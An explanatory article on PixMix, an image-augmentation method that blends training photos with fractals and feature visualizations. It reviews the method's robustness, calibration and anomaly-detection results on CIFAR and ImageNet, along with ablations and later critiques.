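# PixMix: an image augmentation method that improves robustness, calibration and anomaly detection together

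## The five safety measures and Hendrycks's research programme, 2016 to 2021

PixMix is a data augmentation method for image classifiers, meaning that it alters the pictures a neural network learns from. It blends training photographs with fractals and with synthetic pictures that strongly excite a network's units. Dan Hendrycks and Andy Zou, then at the University of California, Berkeley, published it with five co-authors in December 2021 and presented it in 2022 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. In *PIXMIX*, they judged the method by five tests of reliability that they call safety measures: corruptions, consistency, adversaries, calibration and anomaly detection. They reported that it improved all five at once, which no earlier augmentation method had done. Hendrycks had helped design most of these tests over the preceding five years.

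An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers train it on pictures that people have labelled, then count how often it labels new ones correctly. Most of the work described here uses the CIFAR sets and ImageNet. The two CIFAR sets, one with 10 classes and the other with 100, each hold 50,000 colour pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, all 32 pixels square. ImageNet holds 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

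The classifier computes a raw number for each class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and people usually read that probability as its confidence.

Data augmentation changes the training pictures but keeps their labels. A picture of a dog keeps the label "dog" after it is cropped or mirrored, and a network trained on many such variants depends less on where the dog is in the frame. Random cropping and flipping are so routine that the PixMix experiments use a classifier trained with only these two as the baseline.

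### Anomalies and calibration

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) began the series of tests with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They worried that doctors would have no reason to double-check a wrong diagnosis if a model made it with high confidence.

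They also found that the score is more useful for ranking pictures than as a literal probability. Confidence tends to be lower on misclassified or unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, even when it is high in absolute terms. A detector can therefore flag pictures with a low maximum softmax probability, without any extra machinery. Hendrycks and Gimpel evaluated the detector using AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal picture. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. If the normal pictures are animals and the anomalies are house numbers, an AUROC of 90% means that the house number gets the higher score in nine pairs out of ten. Although the noise drew 91% confidence, the detector separated it from real digits with an AUROC of 90%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which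 Hendrycks co-wrote, credits this work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

The PixMix paper measures anomaly detection by averaging AUROC over seven kinds of unfamiliar image: two kinds of random noise, computer-generated blobs, textures, house numbers and two collections of scenes. The first three are patterns no camera would produce, and each has the same weight in the average as each set of photographs.

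Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, moved from testing to training. They trained an existing classifier further on its usual labelled pictures and a large set of known outliers from the web. They minimised the ordinary classification loss plus λ times a penalty (λ = 0.5 for images) that grows as the output on an outlier departs from equal probability for every class. AUROC on new kinds of anomaly rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. The choice of outliers mattered. When the outliers were made by adding noise to ordinary pictures, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected other anomalies no better than before. A CIFAR-100 classifier given only CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers also hardly improved.

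The PixMix authors also took their calibration measure from the Outlier Exposure paper. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes at 70% confidence, 70% are right. RMS calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy:

√ E[ (P(correct | confidence = c) − c)² ]

To measure root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If half the predictions are overconfident by 10 points and half by 30, the error is about 22 points, above the plain average of 20 because squaring gives larger gaps more weight. The main CIFAR calibration figures in the PixMix paper are for corrupted images, on which calibration is worse. The baseline CIFAR-100 classifier has an RMS calibration error of 14.6% on clean test images and 31.2% on corrupted ones.

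### Corruptions and consistency

The damaged pictures come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Much robustness research at the time dealt with deliberate attacks, and they wanted a test for the ordinary problems that affect photographs. For ImageNet-C they applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five severities: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital distortions such as pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same idea to CIFAR's small pictures. Researchers are meant to use these corruptions only for testing, because testing a network on fog after training it on fog shows little about how it handles unexpected corruptions.

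The score, called mean corruption error (mCE), is calculated differently on the two collections. On CIFAR it is the average error rate, so a classifier that scores 50% mislabels half of the corrupted pictures. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities of a corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, scored 76.7%, which means that its error rates were on average about three quarters of AlexNet's.

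Consistency concerns smaller changes. ImageNet-P consists of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding one pixel at a time, and there are ten kinds of change. The flip probability is the share of frames whose predicted class differs from that of the frame before:

P( f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) )

If a classifier's answer changes from "kettle" to "teapot" and back as a kettle slides across the frame, that counts as two flips. For sequences of random noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead of the previous one. ResNet-18, a smaller network, changed its answer between 15.6% of adjacent pairs of frames when the object slowly changed size. The mean flip rate, or mFR, again divides by AlexNet's figure on ImageNet and averages over the ten kinds of perturbation. The PixMix paper describes mFR as the probability of a flip, which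 fits its CIFAR numbers, but its ImageNet baseline of 58.0% is the normalised figure, meaning that ResNet-50 flips 58% as often as AlexNet. The mFR does not depend on whether the answers are right, so a classifier that output "kettle" for every picture would score zero, the best possible score.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected new data for *The Many Faces of Robustness* to test whether gains on artificial corruptions carried over to other changes in images, which other researchers had doubted. ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50's error on those classes rose from 7.9% on photographs to 63.9% on renditions. The best combination of augmentations reduced it to 53.2%, so some of the benefit transferred. Little of it transferred to shopfronts from Google Street View. Classifiers trained on North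 American shops made about twice as many errors on French ones, and no augmentation helped much. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they had tried improved robustness consistently. The PixMix paper uses ImageNet-R as a supplementary test, alongside a second set of corruptions by other researchers.

### Adversaries

The adversarial test came from outside Hendrycks's group. Someone who knows the inner workings of a network can search for the exact change to a picture that does most harm, and the usual way to search is projected gradient descent, due to Aleksander Madry and colleagues. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Each step has the form

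x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) )

The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the true label. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves the value a small distance α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original picture. After enough rounds, the classifier may label a picture of a cat as a truck, even though the picture looks unchanged to a person.

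The PixMix paper uses a 20-step attack that changes each colour value by at most 2 parts in 255. The score is the error rate on the attacked pictures. The paper reports this score only for CIFAR, because on ImageNet the accuracy of every method tested fell to zero under the attack. Its ImageNet results therefore cover four of the five measures.

### The 2021 roadmap

Three months before PixMix appeared, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave these separate tests a common justification. The paper, by four researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, set out a research agenda for machine learning (ML) with "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". It divided the field into four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, and monitoring means noticing them. Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Systemic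 safety covers the surroundings in which people use the models, such as computer security and the quality of institutional decisions.

They count robustness as part of safety because models can fail dangerously in rare situations. A stop sign may be tilted or half hidden, and a driver should ignore one printed on a shirt. A car that gets such a case wrong can kill someone, and they argue that collecting more driving data has not solved the problem. Deliberate attacks matter because an intruder or a piece of malware can exploit the same weaknesses to evade a detector. They also link robustness to alignment. If a neural network stands in for human preferences and a second system is trained to maximise its score, the second system is rewarded for finding the first one's errors, much as an attacker would be. Calibration helps human supervisors decide when to trust a model and when to override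 it. Anomaly detectors can warn operators of trouble, as alarms do in a nuclear plant, and can flag new kinds of misuse.

These are reasonable grounds for caring about the properties, though a stop sign on a shirt is very different from a blurred picture 32 pixels wide. The same authors recommended harder tests than PixMix would face, with shifts in the data extreme enough to cause large drops in accuracy. They also warned against concentrating on attacks that make only tiny changes to each pixel, which is the kind used in the PixMix paper.

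A revised version of the roadmap, which cites PixMix as an example of useful augmentation, lists twelve problems under the four areas. The five measures fall under four of them:

| Safety measure | Problem in the roadmap | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions, consistency | Black swans and tail risks | Robustness |
| Adversaries | Adversarial robustness | Robustness |
| Calibration | Representative model outputs | Monitoring |
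| Anomaly detection | Anomaly detection | Monitoring |

Even there the coverage is partial, since "representative outputs" also includes honesty in language models. The five measures do not cover hidden functions, such as backdoors that an attacker plants during training, or abilities that a model's designers do not know about. They also leave out all five alignment problems and both systemic ones. The improvement PixMix reports on "all existing safety measures" is therefore within two of the four areas that Hendrycks himself had drawn up.

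### Gains that cost something elsewhere

By 2021 researchers had methods that helped with each measure, but the methods tended to interfere with one another. Much of the PixMix paper's evidence for this comes from *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2019). Chun and colleagues repeatedly trained one large network on CIFAR-100, changing only the training technique, and ran each version through the same tests. (The PixMix paper gives the dataset as CIFAR-10-C.) The techniques included Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training picture, Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another. The adversarial attack used in the tests was a single-step relative of projected gradient descent. All figures are percentages, and lower is better, even for anomaly detection,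 which they scored by error rate rather than AUROC.

| Training method | Clean error | Error under attack | Corruption error | Calibration error | Anomaly detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.45 | 84.20 | 45.11 | 8.00 | 18.05 |
| Cutout | 16.53 | 91.07 | 51.65 | 7.67 | 28.73 |
| Mixup | 15.63 | 63.85 | 42.81 | 7.89 | 39.09 |
| CutMix | 14.23 | 88.88 | 49.83 | 4.92 | 10.95 |
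| Gaussian noise | 19.49 | 85.08 | 42.01 | 9.79 | 25.16 |
| Adversarial training | 26.85 | 51.80 | 51.85 | 8.71 | 28.06 |
| Cutout + ShakeDrop + label smoothing | 13.49 | 69.59 | 43.86 | 1.45 | 18.40 |

Mixup made the network more robust to corruptions and attacks but more than doubled its errors in detecting anomalies. CutMix made it less robust to corruptions and attacks but reduced its anomaly detection errors. The PixMix paper suggests that training a network to give steady answers on unusual images seems to make it worse at recognising that they are unusual. The results for Mixup, CutMix and Gaussian noise fit that explanation, but Cutout does not, because it did worse on both corruptions and anomalies.

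Chun and colleagues drew a more hopeful lesson. The last row of the table combines Cutout with ShakeDrop, which adds randomness inside the network during training, and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. This combination beat the baseline on every measure except anomaly detection, where it was 0.35 points worse. So the conflict came from the available methods, and the table gives little reason to think it is unavoidable.

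Adversarial training had the worst side effects. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes how it alternates between constructing attacked pictures and adjusting the network to classify them correctly. The title suggests that researchers were still trying to recover the lost clean accuracy in 2024. In Chun's experiment, clean error rose by more than ten points. On the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the error on ordinary photographs from 7.9% to 25.1%. An appendix to the PixMix paper gives the fullest results, for ImageNet. Clean error rose from 23.9% to 45.5% and mCE from 78.2% to 92.6%, while the AUROC for anomalies fell from 79.7% to 69.8%.

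Results in the same appendix undercut the paper's opening remark that adversarial training "only improves adversarial robustness". Adversarial training cut the mean flip rate from 58.0% to 38.5%, lower than PixMix's, and slightly reduced calibration error on corrupted images, from 12.0% to 10.2%. Some of that stability may be worth little in a network that mislabels nearly half of all clean images. Still, adversarial training brought gains as well as losses beyond adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted PixMix to be a Pareto improvement on the baseline, meaning a single change to training that would improve some of the five measures and worsen none.

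## How PixMix alters a training image, and which part does the work

Hendrycks and colleagues built PixMix on the difference between randomness and structure. At a NeurIPS workshop in December 2021, they argued that earlier augmentations added randomness to the training set but little "structural complexity", and that fractals could supply it. An image of random noise can't be described much more briefly than by listing its pixel values, yet it contains no shapes or repeated motifs. A fractal, whose small parts resemble the whole, is far more organised, even if a few lines of code can produce it.

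### Synthetic pictures as training material

Researchers already knew that fractals can prepare a network for photographs. Networks often go through a first stage of training, called pretraining, on a large general collection before they learn a particular task. Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, replaced the usual photographs at this stage with FractalDB, a million computer-generated fractals in 1,000 classes. To make a class, a program picks between two and eight random transformations of the plane, each of the form

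x ← A·x + b

Here x is a point, the matrix A rotates and stretches it, and b shifts it. The program applies one of the transformations at random, draws a dot where the point lands, and repeats this about 200,000 times until the dots form a fractal. Slightly different values of A and b give other fractals of the same class, so nobody has to label the images.

A network pretrained on FractalDB and then trained on CIFAR-100 reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 62.7% without pretraining and 84.6% with ImageNet pretraining. Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, gave 71.1%, so fractals were not needed for much of the benefit. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) describes a set of only 1,000 fractals that pretrains networks at least as well as FractalDB's million.

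In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) compared more kinds of synthetic image. "Dead leaves" images are random shapes that overlap until they cover the canvas. "Spectrum" images are noise with roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail found in photographs. Another set came from an untrained version of StyleGAN, an image generator. The researchers pretrained a network on each set without labels, then tested how well a simple classifier could use its features to sort photographs into 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 58.7% after pretraining on StyleGAN images, 56.0% on an enriched version of the spectrum images and 44.1% on FractalDB, compared with 86.1% on real ImageNet photographs.

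They concluded that good synthetic pictures need diversity and "naturalism", meaning some of the statistical structure of real images. The PixMix paper cites them for "structural complexity and diversity", which is a slightly different claim, since noise can be adjusted to have natural statistics.

Hendrycks and colleagues used such pictures for augmentation instead of pretraining. They downloaded 14,230 fractals from curated collections on DeviantArt, an art-sharing site. These are colourful and elaborate, unlike the black-and-white patterns of FractalDB. The other 4,700 pictures in the mixing set are feature visualizations from the online library OpenAI Microscope. To make one, a program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that a chosen unit in a trained network responds more strongly. Researchers normally use these pictures to study what a unit detects. Those in the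 PixMix set come from the early layers of several networks.

### The procedure for one image

For each training photograph, PixMix draws one picture at random from the mixing set. About three in four are fractals. It then works as follows:

1. With a probability of one half, it applies one standard augmentation to the photograph, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels. Otherwise it leaves the photograph alone.
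2. It chooses a number of mixing rounds from 0 to k, all equally likely. The default k is 4.
3. In each round it picks, with equal chances, either the mixing picture or a freshly augmented copy of the original photograph. It blends this into the current image by adding or multiplying, again with equal chances, and clips any pixel value that falls outside the permitted range.

The label stays the same throughout, since a fractal belongs to none of the classes.

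With k = 4, an image goes through two rounds on average. It stays unaltered, apart from the usual cropping and flipping, only if it gets no initial augmentation and no rounds, which happens 1/2 × 1/5 = 10% of the time. The chance that n rounds all pick the augmented copy is (1/2)ⁿ. Averaged over n from 0 to 4, this is about 39%, so about 61% of training images are mixed with a picture from the mixing set at least once.

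The blending weights appear in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix*, part of a software library that adapts the official code. In each round the current image x has weight a and the picture blended into it, m, has weight b:

add: a·x + b·m  (pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1)

multiply: xᵃ · mᵇ  (pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 2)

On both scales a mid-grey m has no effect, since it counts as 0 in the sum and 1 in the product. The weights come from the beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1; Beta(p, q) has an average of p/(p + q). Half the time

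a ~ Beta(β, 1) and b ~ Beta(1, β)

and the other half

a = 1 + Beta(1, β) and b = −Beta(1, β)

with a separate random draw for each. At the CIFAR setting of β = 3, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25 in the first case, and 1.25 and −0.25 in the second.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 in the photograph and 0.2 in the fractal, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. Addition first rescales these values to 0.6 and −0.6. The sum is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is 0.65 on the 0-to-1 scale. Multiplication rescales them to 1.6 and 0.4, and 1.6^0.75 × 0.4^0.25 is about 1.13, or 0.57 on the 0-to-1 scale. Both operations darken the pixel, multiplication more than addition.

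With a = 1.25 and b = −0.25, the same dark fractal pixel brightens the photograph. Addition gives 0.95, and multiplication gives 1.13, which the program clips to 1. In these rounds PixMix adds something like a faint negative of the fractal to the photograph. The code uses a negative weight in half of its rounds, although the paper describes "conic combinations", whose weights may add up to any total but cannot be negative.

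### Comparison with AugMix

The earlier method most similar to PixMix is *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which blends each photograph only with altered versions of itself. AugMix sends the photograph through three chains of one to three random operations, takes a randomly weighted average of the three results, and blends that average with the original. It also adds a term to the training loss, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, that penalises the network for giving different class probabilities to the original and two augmented versions.

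AugMix applies an average of six operations, and at most nine, to make an augmented image. PixMix applies an average of one and a half, and at most five, in addition to blending in the mixing picture. AugMix's extra loss term also needs at least three times the memory per batch, so Hendrycks and colleagues left it out when they compared the two methods.

The two methods also differ in the operations they use. The AugMix team removed colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness adjustments because they overlap with the test corruptions. All four are among the thirteen original PixMix operations that pytorch-ood lists, and the training commands that Hendrycks and colleagues published switch on an option called "all-ops". Yet the PixMix paper describes its training augmentations as non-overlapping. Brightness and contrast are two of the fifteen test corruptions, so including them in training could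 have given PixMix an unfair advantage. This seems to have made little difference on ImageNet. Based on the paper's error for each corruption, leaving out those two reduces the average improvement over the baseline only from 12.4 points to 12.2.

### What the mixing set contributes

Hendrycks and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see what it contributes. The CIFAR-100 results below are all percentages, and lower is better except for AUROC.

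| Blended into the photograph | Clean error | mCE | mFR | Adversarial error | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 21.3 | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Augmented copies only | 19.9 | 34.1 | 6.4 | 96.7 | 15.5 | 86.5 |
| Mixing set only | 20.6 | 31.1 | 6.2 | 94.2 | 6.0 | 89.7 |
| Both (PixMix) | 20.3 | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

Blending a photograph with augmented copies of itself, without any fractals, lowers mCE from 50.0% to 34.1%, which is 15.9 of the 19.5 points that PixMix gains. This variant also delivers about two thirds of the improvement in calibration and three quarters of the improvement in anomaly detection. But these shares depend on which ingredient is added first. The mixing set alone lowers mCE to 31.1%, and adding the augmented copies then lowers it by only another 0.6 points, so either ingredient alone can produce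 most of the reduction in mCE.

Without the mixing set, the augmented copies still make a real difference to four of the five measures. The exception is adversarial error, which they barely change, while the full method lowers it by 3.9 points.

The paper then replaces the default mixing set with others but keeps the augmented copies. The "300K" set consists of real web images that Hendrycks had collected for Outlier Exposure.

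| Mixing set | Clean error | mCE | Adversarial error | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead leaves | 21.3 | 36.2 | 94.1 | 15.8 | 81.8 |
| Spectrum (enriched) | 20.7 | 36.1 | 94.4 | 15.9 | 85.8 |
| Untrained StyleGAN | 20.4 | 37.3 | 97.0 | 14.9 | 83.7 |
| FractalDB | 20.3 | 33.9 | 98.2 | 12.0 | 82.5 |
| 300K real images | 19.6 | 34.5 | 94.7 | 12.9 | 86.2 |
| DeviantArt fractals | 20.3 | 32.3 | 95.5 | 8.7 | 88.9 |
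| Feature visualizations | 21.5 | 30.3 | 91.5 | 9.9 | 88.1 |
| Fractals and visualizations | 20.3 | 30.5 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that structural complexity in the mixing set is important. Surprisingly, though, most mixing sets did no better on mCE or AUROC than augmented copies alone, which gave an mCE of 34.1% and an AUROC of 86.5% in the first table. None of the first five sets matches that AUROC, and only FractalDB improves on that mCE, by 0.2 points. With FractalDB or StyleGAN pictures, PixMix would also have been slightly worse than the baseline against attacks, and so not a Pareto improvement.

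The DeviantArt fractals and the feature visualizations clearly contain something useful, but the table does not show that it is structural complexity. FractalDB consists of strictly mathematical fractals, and they do worse than the artists' fractals on every safety measure in the table. The artists' pictures also have colour, and people selected them for being interesting to look at. Photographs from the web also have plenty of organised structure. Success in pretraining is no guide to success in PixMix. StyleGAN pictures did better in pretraining than the enriched spectrum images, which did better than FractalDB, but the order is exactly reversed for mCE in PixMix. The comparison does not measure each set's complexity, so it cannot properly test whether the results follow it.

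### Feature visualizations and borrowed knowledge

Fractals inspired PixMix, but feature visualizations contribute more to robustness. Used alone, feature visualizations give the lowest mCE and adversarial error in the table, although their clean error is slightly above the baseline's 21.3%. Fractals do better on clean accuracy, calibration and anomaly detection, which is a practical reason to use both.

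Feature visualizations come from trained networks, so they might help by passing on some of what those networks have learned, rather than through their complexity. Knowledge distillation does this deliberately by training one network on the outputs of another. To check, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, mixing in only visualizations from a network with the same design and training data. Its mCE was 64.3%, against 65.8% with the full mixing set and 68.2% with fractals alone. Its calibration error was 7.1%, slightly higher than the 6.3% with the full set. The gains on ImageNet therefore do not require visualizations from a network with a better design or more training data.

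The check is less reassuring for CIFAR. Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025) note in *MoireDB* that the networks behind the visualizations had mostly trained on ImageNet, which is much larger than CIFAR. In another ablation, the visualizations came from the CIFAR-100 network itself and were recomputed during training. The robustness gains remained, with mCE at 31.4% and adversarial error at 90.6%. But calibration error rose to 12.7% and AUROC fell to 86.7%, about the level of augmented copies alone, so outside knowledge may still explain the gains on those two measures.

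The mixing settings matter much less than the pictures mixed in. Across nine combinations of k from 2 to 4 and β from 3 to 5, mCE on CIFAR-100 stayed between 30.5% and 31.6%, and clean error between 19.7% and 20.3%.

### Other explanations

Results from a later method also make the choice of pictures look less important. *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) blends synthetic pictures into whole photographs and into patches of them, alongside ordinary augmentations and with more ways of combining pixels. Across six mixing sets on CIFAR-100, including dead leaves, spectrum noise, FractalDB and the PixMix set, mCE ranged only from 28.4% to 29.2%, whereas the sets in the PixMix ablation were seven points apart. Computer-drawn contours did best, and the PixMix set scored 28.8%. Blending itself still mattered, since mCE rose from 28.6% to 33% without whole-image blending. A more varied procedure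 therefore seems able to make up for a plainer mixing set on corruptions. The PixMix pictures may keep an advantage in adversarial error and anomaly detection, which *IPMix* does not report for the different sets.

*Understanding Data Augmentation from a Robustness Perspective* (2023) has an explanation that fits this result better. It argues that irrelevant texture makes small details hard to recognise on their own, so the network learns to rely on the wider context. An eye with a fractal over it, for example, is still easy to recognise as part of a face. If so, any texture that disrupts local detail should help to some extent.

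A mathematical argument for a newer fractal method also gives no special role to organised structure. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *$S^2$-FracMix*, blend fractals only into the visually prominent parts of a photograph, because they think that covering the whole image damages its content. They treat the fractal as a random disturbance that averages to zero, and approximate its effect on the training loss as

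average loss ≈ loss without the fractal + (λ²/6) · tr(H·Σ)

λ is the fractal's blending weight. H describes how sharply the loss curves as pixel values change, and Σ describes how the fractal's pixels vary together in the chosen regions. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. Training to reduce the second term makes the loss flatter in the directions fractals vary, so small disturbances of that kind do less harm. In this approximation, plain noise with the same Σ would work as well as a fractal. In PixMix, the enriched spectrum noise did worse than the DeviantArt fractals, which suggests that the approximation misses something, but the two sets were not matched to have the same Σ.

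### A mixing set without copyright problems

Fractals and feature visualizations perform best but are awkward to use. Matsuo and colleagues point out that copyright protects some of the DeviantArt fractals, which makes commercial use of the PixMix set questionable. Feature visualizations require several networks trained on large image collections, and neither source can supply unlimited pictures.

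Their replacement, MoireDB, is generated entirely from a formula. Moiré patterns are the ripples that appear when two fine, regular patterns overlap. For each picture, a program superimposes one to three sets of concentric rings with random centres. The brightness of each set varies with the distance r from its centre as cos(νπr), where ν is a random number that sets the spacing. Matsuo and colleagues generated 14,230 pictures, the same number as the DeviantArt fractals, and used them in the PixMix procedure. The table gives error rates in per cent.

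| Test | DeviantArt fractals | Feature visualizations | FractalDB | MoireDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 10.8 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 33.3 | 30.3 | 35.0 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversaries | 82.0 | 78.6 | 92.2 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100, adversaries | 93.2 | 92.3 | 98.5 | 95.4 |

MoireDB clearly beats the artists' fractals on corruptions and roughly equals feature visualizations. In Matsuo and colleagues' own results, feature visualizations did better on CIFAR-100, although they write that MoireDB did best on both CIFAR sets. MoireDB is especially good against glass blur, with a CIFAR-100 error of 39.8%, compared with 60.4% for the artists' fractals. Feature visualizations are better against noise and attacks.

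Matsuo and colleagues chose moiré patterns because of their link to optical illusions, which they expected to make networks more robust. They did not compare moiré patterns with similar patterns that produce no illusion, so this explanation is as uncertain as the one based on structural complexity. Their result does show that overlapping rings can replace thousands of hand-picked artworks for improving robustness to corruptions. They did not test calibration or anomaly detection, where the artists' fractals had done better than feature visualizations.

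## What the 2022 paper measured, and what later tests found

Hendrycks and colleagues trained their CIFAR classifiers from scratch for 100 epochs, or full passes through the training images. The network was a Wide ResNet 40-4, which has 40 layers and is four times as wide as the standard design. For ImageNet, they took a fully trained ResNet-50 and trained it for 90 more epochs, because strong augmentation can take longer to improve results.

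Their CIFAR-100 results are below, in per cent. Lower is better except for AUROC.

| Training method | Clean error | mCE | mFR | Adversarial error | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.3 | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Mixup | 21.1 | 48.0 | 9.5 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| AugMix | 20.6 | 35.4 | 6.5 | 95.6 | 18.8 | 84.9 |
| Outlier Exposure | 21.9 | 50.3 | 11.3 | 97.0 | 13.8 | 90.3 |
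| PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

(The Outlier Exposure figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text has slightly worse ones for corruptions, attacks and calibration.)

PixMix has the best score in every column except AUROC, where Outlier Exposure is one point ahead. Outlier Exposure needs a large collection of real outliers, which PixMix does not use. This result surprised Hendrycks and colleagues, because PixMix trains a network to put ordinary labels on strange-looking pictures, which might be expected to make it worse at detecting anomalies rather than better.

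The gains on CIFAR-10 were similar. The mCE fell from 26.4% to 9.5% and calibration error from 22.7% to 3.7%. Combining PixMix with CutMix reduced calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 6.0%, with almost no change in the other four measures.

On ImageNet the improvements were smaller but still covered all four of the measures reported there:

| Training method | Clean error | mCE | mFR | Calibration error | AUROC |
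|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.9 | 78.2 | 58.0 | 12.0 | 79.7 |
| Cutout | 22.6 | 76.9 | 57.9 | 11.1 | 81.7 |
| AutoAugment | 22.4 | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.0 | 84.4 |
| AugMix | 22.8 | 71.0 | 52.7 | 9.2 | 84.2 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 51.1 | 6.3 | 85.7 |

In the paper's own results, AugMix beat the baseline on every ImageNet measure, as did AutoAugment, which searches for the mix of standard augmentations that gives the best accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless write that the other augmentation methods fell below the baseline on some ImageNet measures, which would make PixMix the first Pareto improvement. AugMix also beat the baseline on all five CIFAR-100 measures. It fell short only on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC for anomalies was 89.2% against the baseline's 91.9%. AutoAugment did worse than the baseline against attacks on both CIFAR datasets. PixMix is therefore the only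 one of these methods that improved every measure on all three datasets, and its gains in robustness were usually the largest. That is a good result, but the gap between PixMix and earlier methods is narrower than the paper suggests.

### The extra training on ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether the ImageNet baseline also received the 90 extra epochs. It probably did not, since its error of 23.9% is almost the same as the 23.8% that *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports for the standard downloadable ResNet-50. Some of the improvement over the baseline might therefore come from longer training rather than from the augmentation.

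Cutout gives a rough estimate of how much of PixMix's gain on ImageNet may come from longer training. Cutout barely improved robustness on CIFAR-100, so if it was also trained for longer on ImageNet, most of its gain there may come from the extra epochs. It matched PixMix's clean error and achieved a third of PixMix's gain in AUROC, but only about a tenth of its gain in mCE. By this estimate, PixMix does improve robustness to corruptions, but its better clean accuracy may have nothing to do with fractals.

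A comparison with equal training supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 200 of the ImageNet classes for 100 epochs, three times with each method. Accuracy was 86.4% with standard training and 85.8% with PixMix. A smaller network may cope less well with heavy augmentation, so the result may not hold for ResNet-50.

### Which corruptions improved

The average improvement in mCE on ImageNet combines large gains on some corruptions with small gains on others. On the three kinds of noise, the PixMix network's normalised error was about 27 points lower than the baseline's. On the four kinds of blur it was less than 4 points lower, and AugMix did better than PixMix. Noise makes up a fifth of the corruptions but accounts for 44% of the total gain. AugMix might have been the better choice for a camera on a moving vehicle, where blur is a likely problem.

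The gains on the second set of corruptions, ImageNet-C̄, were similarly uneven. Error fell from 61.0% to 44.3%, a larger drop than with any rival method. Nearly three quarters of the drop came from four of the ten corruptions: blue noise, plasma noise, concentric waves and waves of a single frequency. All four lay a pattern across the photograph, much as PixMix does with its fractals, so PixMix's training images may have resembled them more than the other methods' did. This can't fully explain the result, because Perlin noise is also a pattern and error on it fell by only 4 points.

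PixMix reduced error on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 60.1%. A method that trains on photographs repainted in artistic styles reached 58.5% but had worse accuracy on clean images.

### How comprehensive the improvement was

The paper's subtitle is "Dreamlike Pictures Comprehensively Improve Safety Measures", and "comprehensively" is hardest to justify for adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-100, the PixMix classifier had an error of 92.9% under attack, so it got about 7 in 100 attacked pictures right, compared with about 3 for the baseline. The attack was also mild. It was limited to changes of 2 parts in 255, whereas the usual adversarial training in the paper's appendix prepares a network for changes of 8 parts. Even so, the attack succeeded every time on ImageNet.

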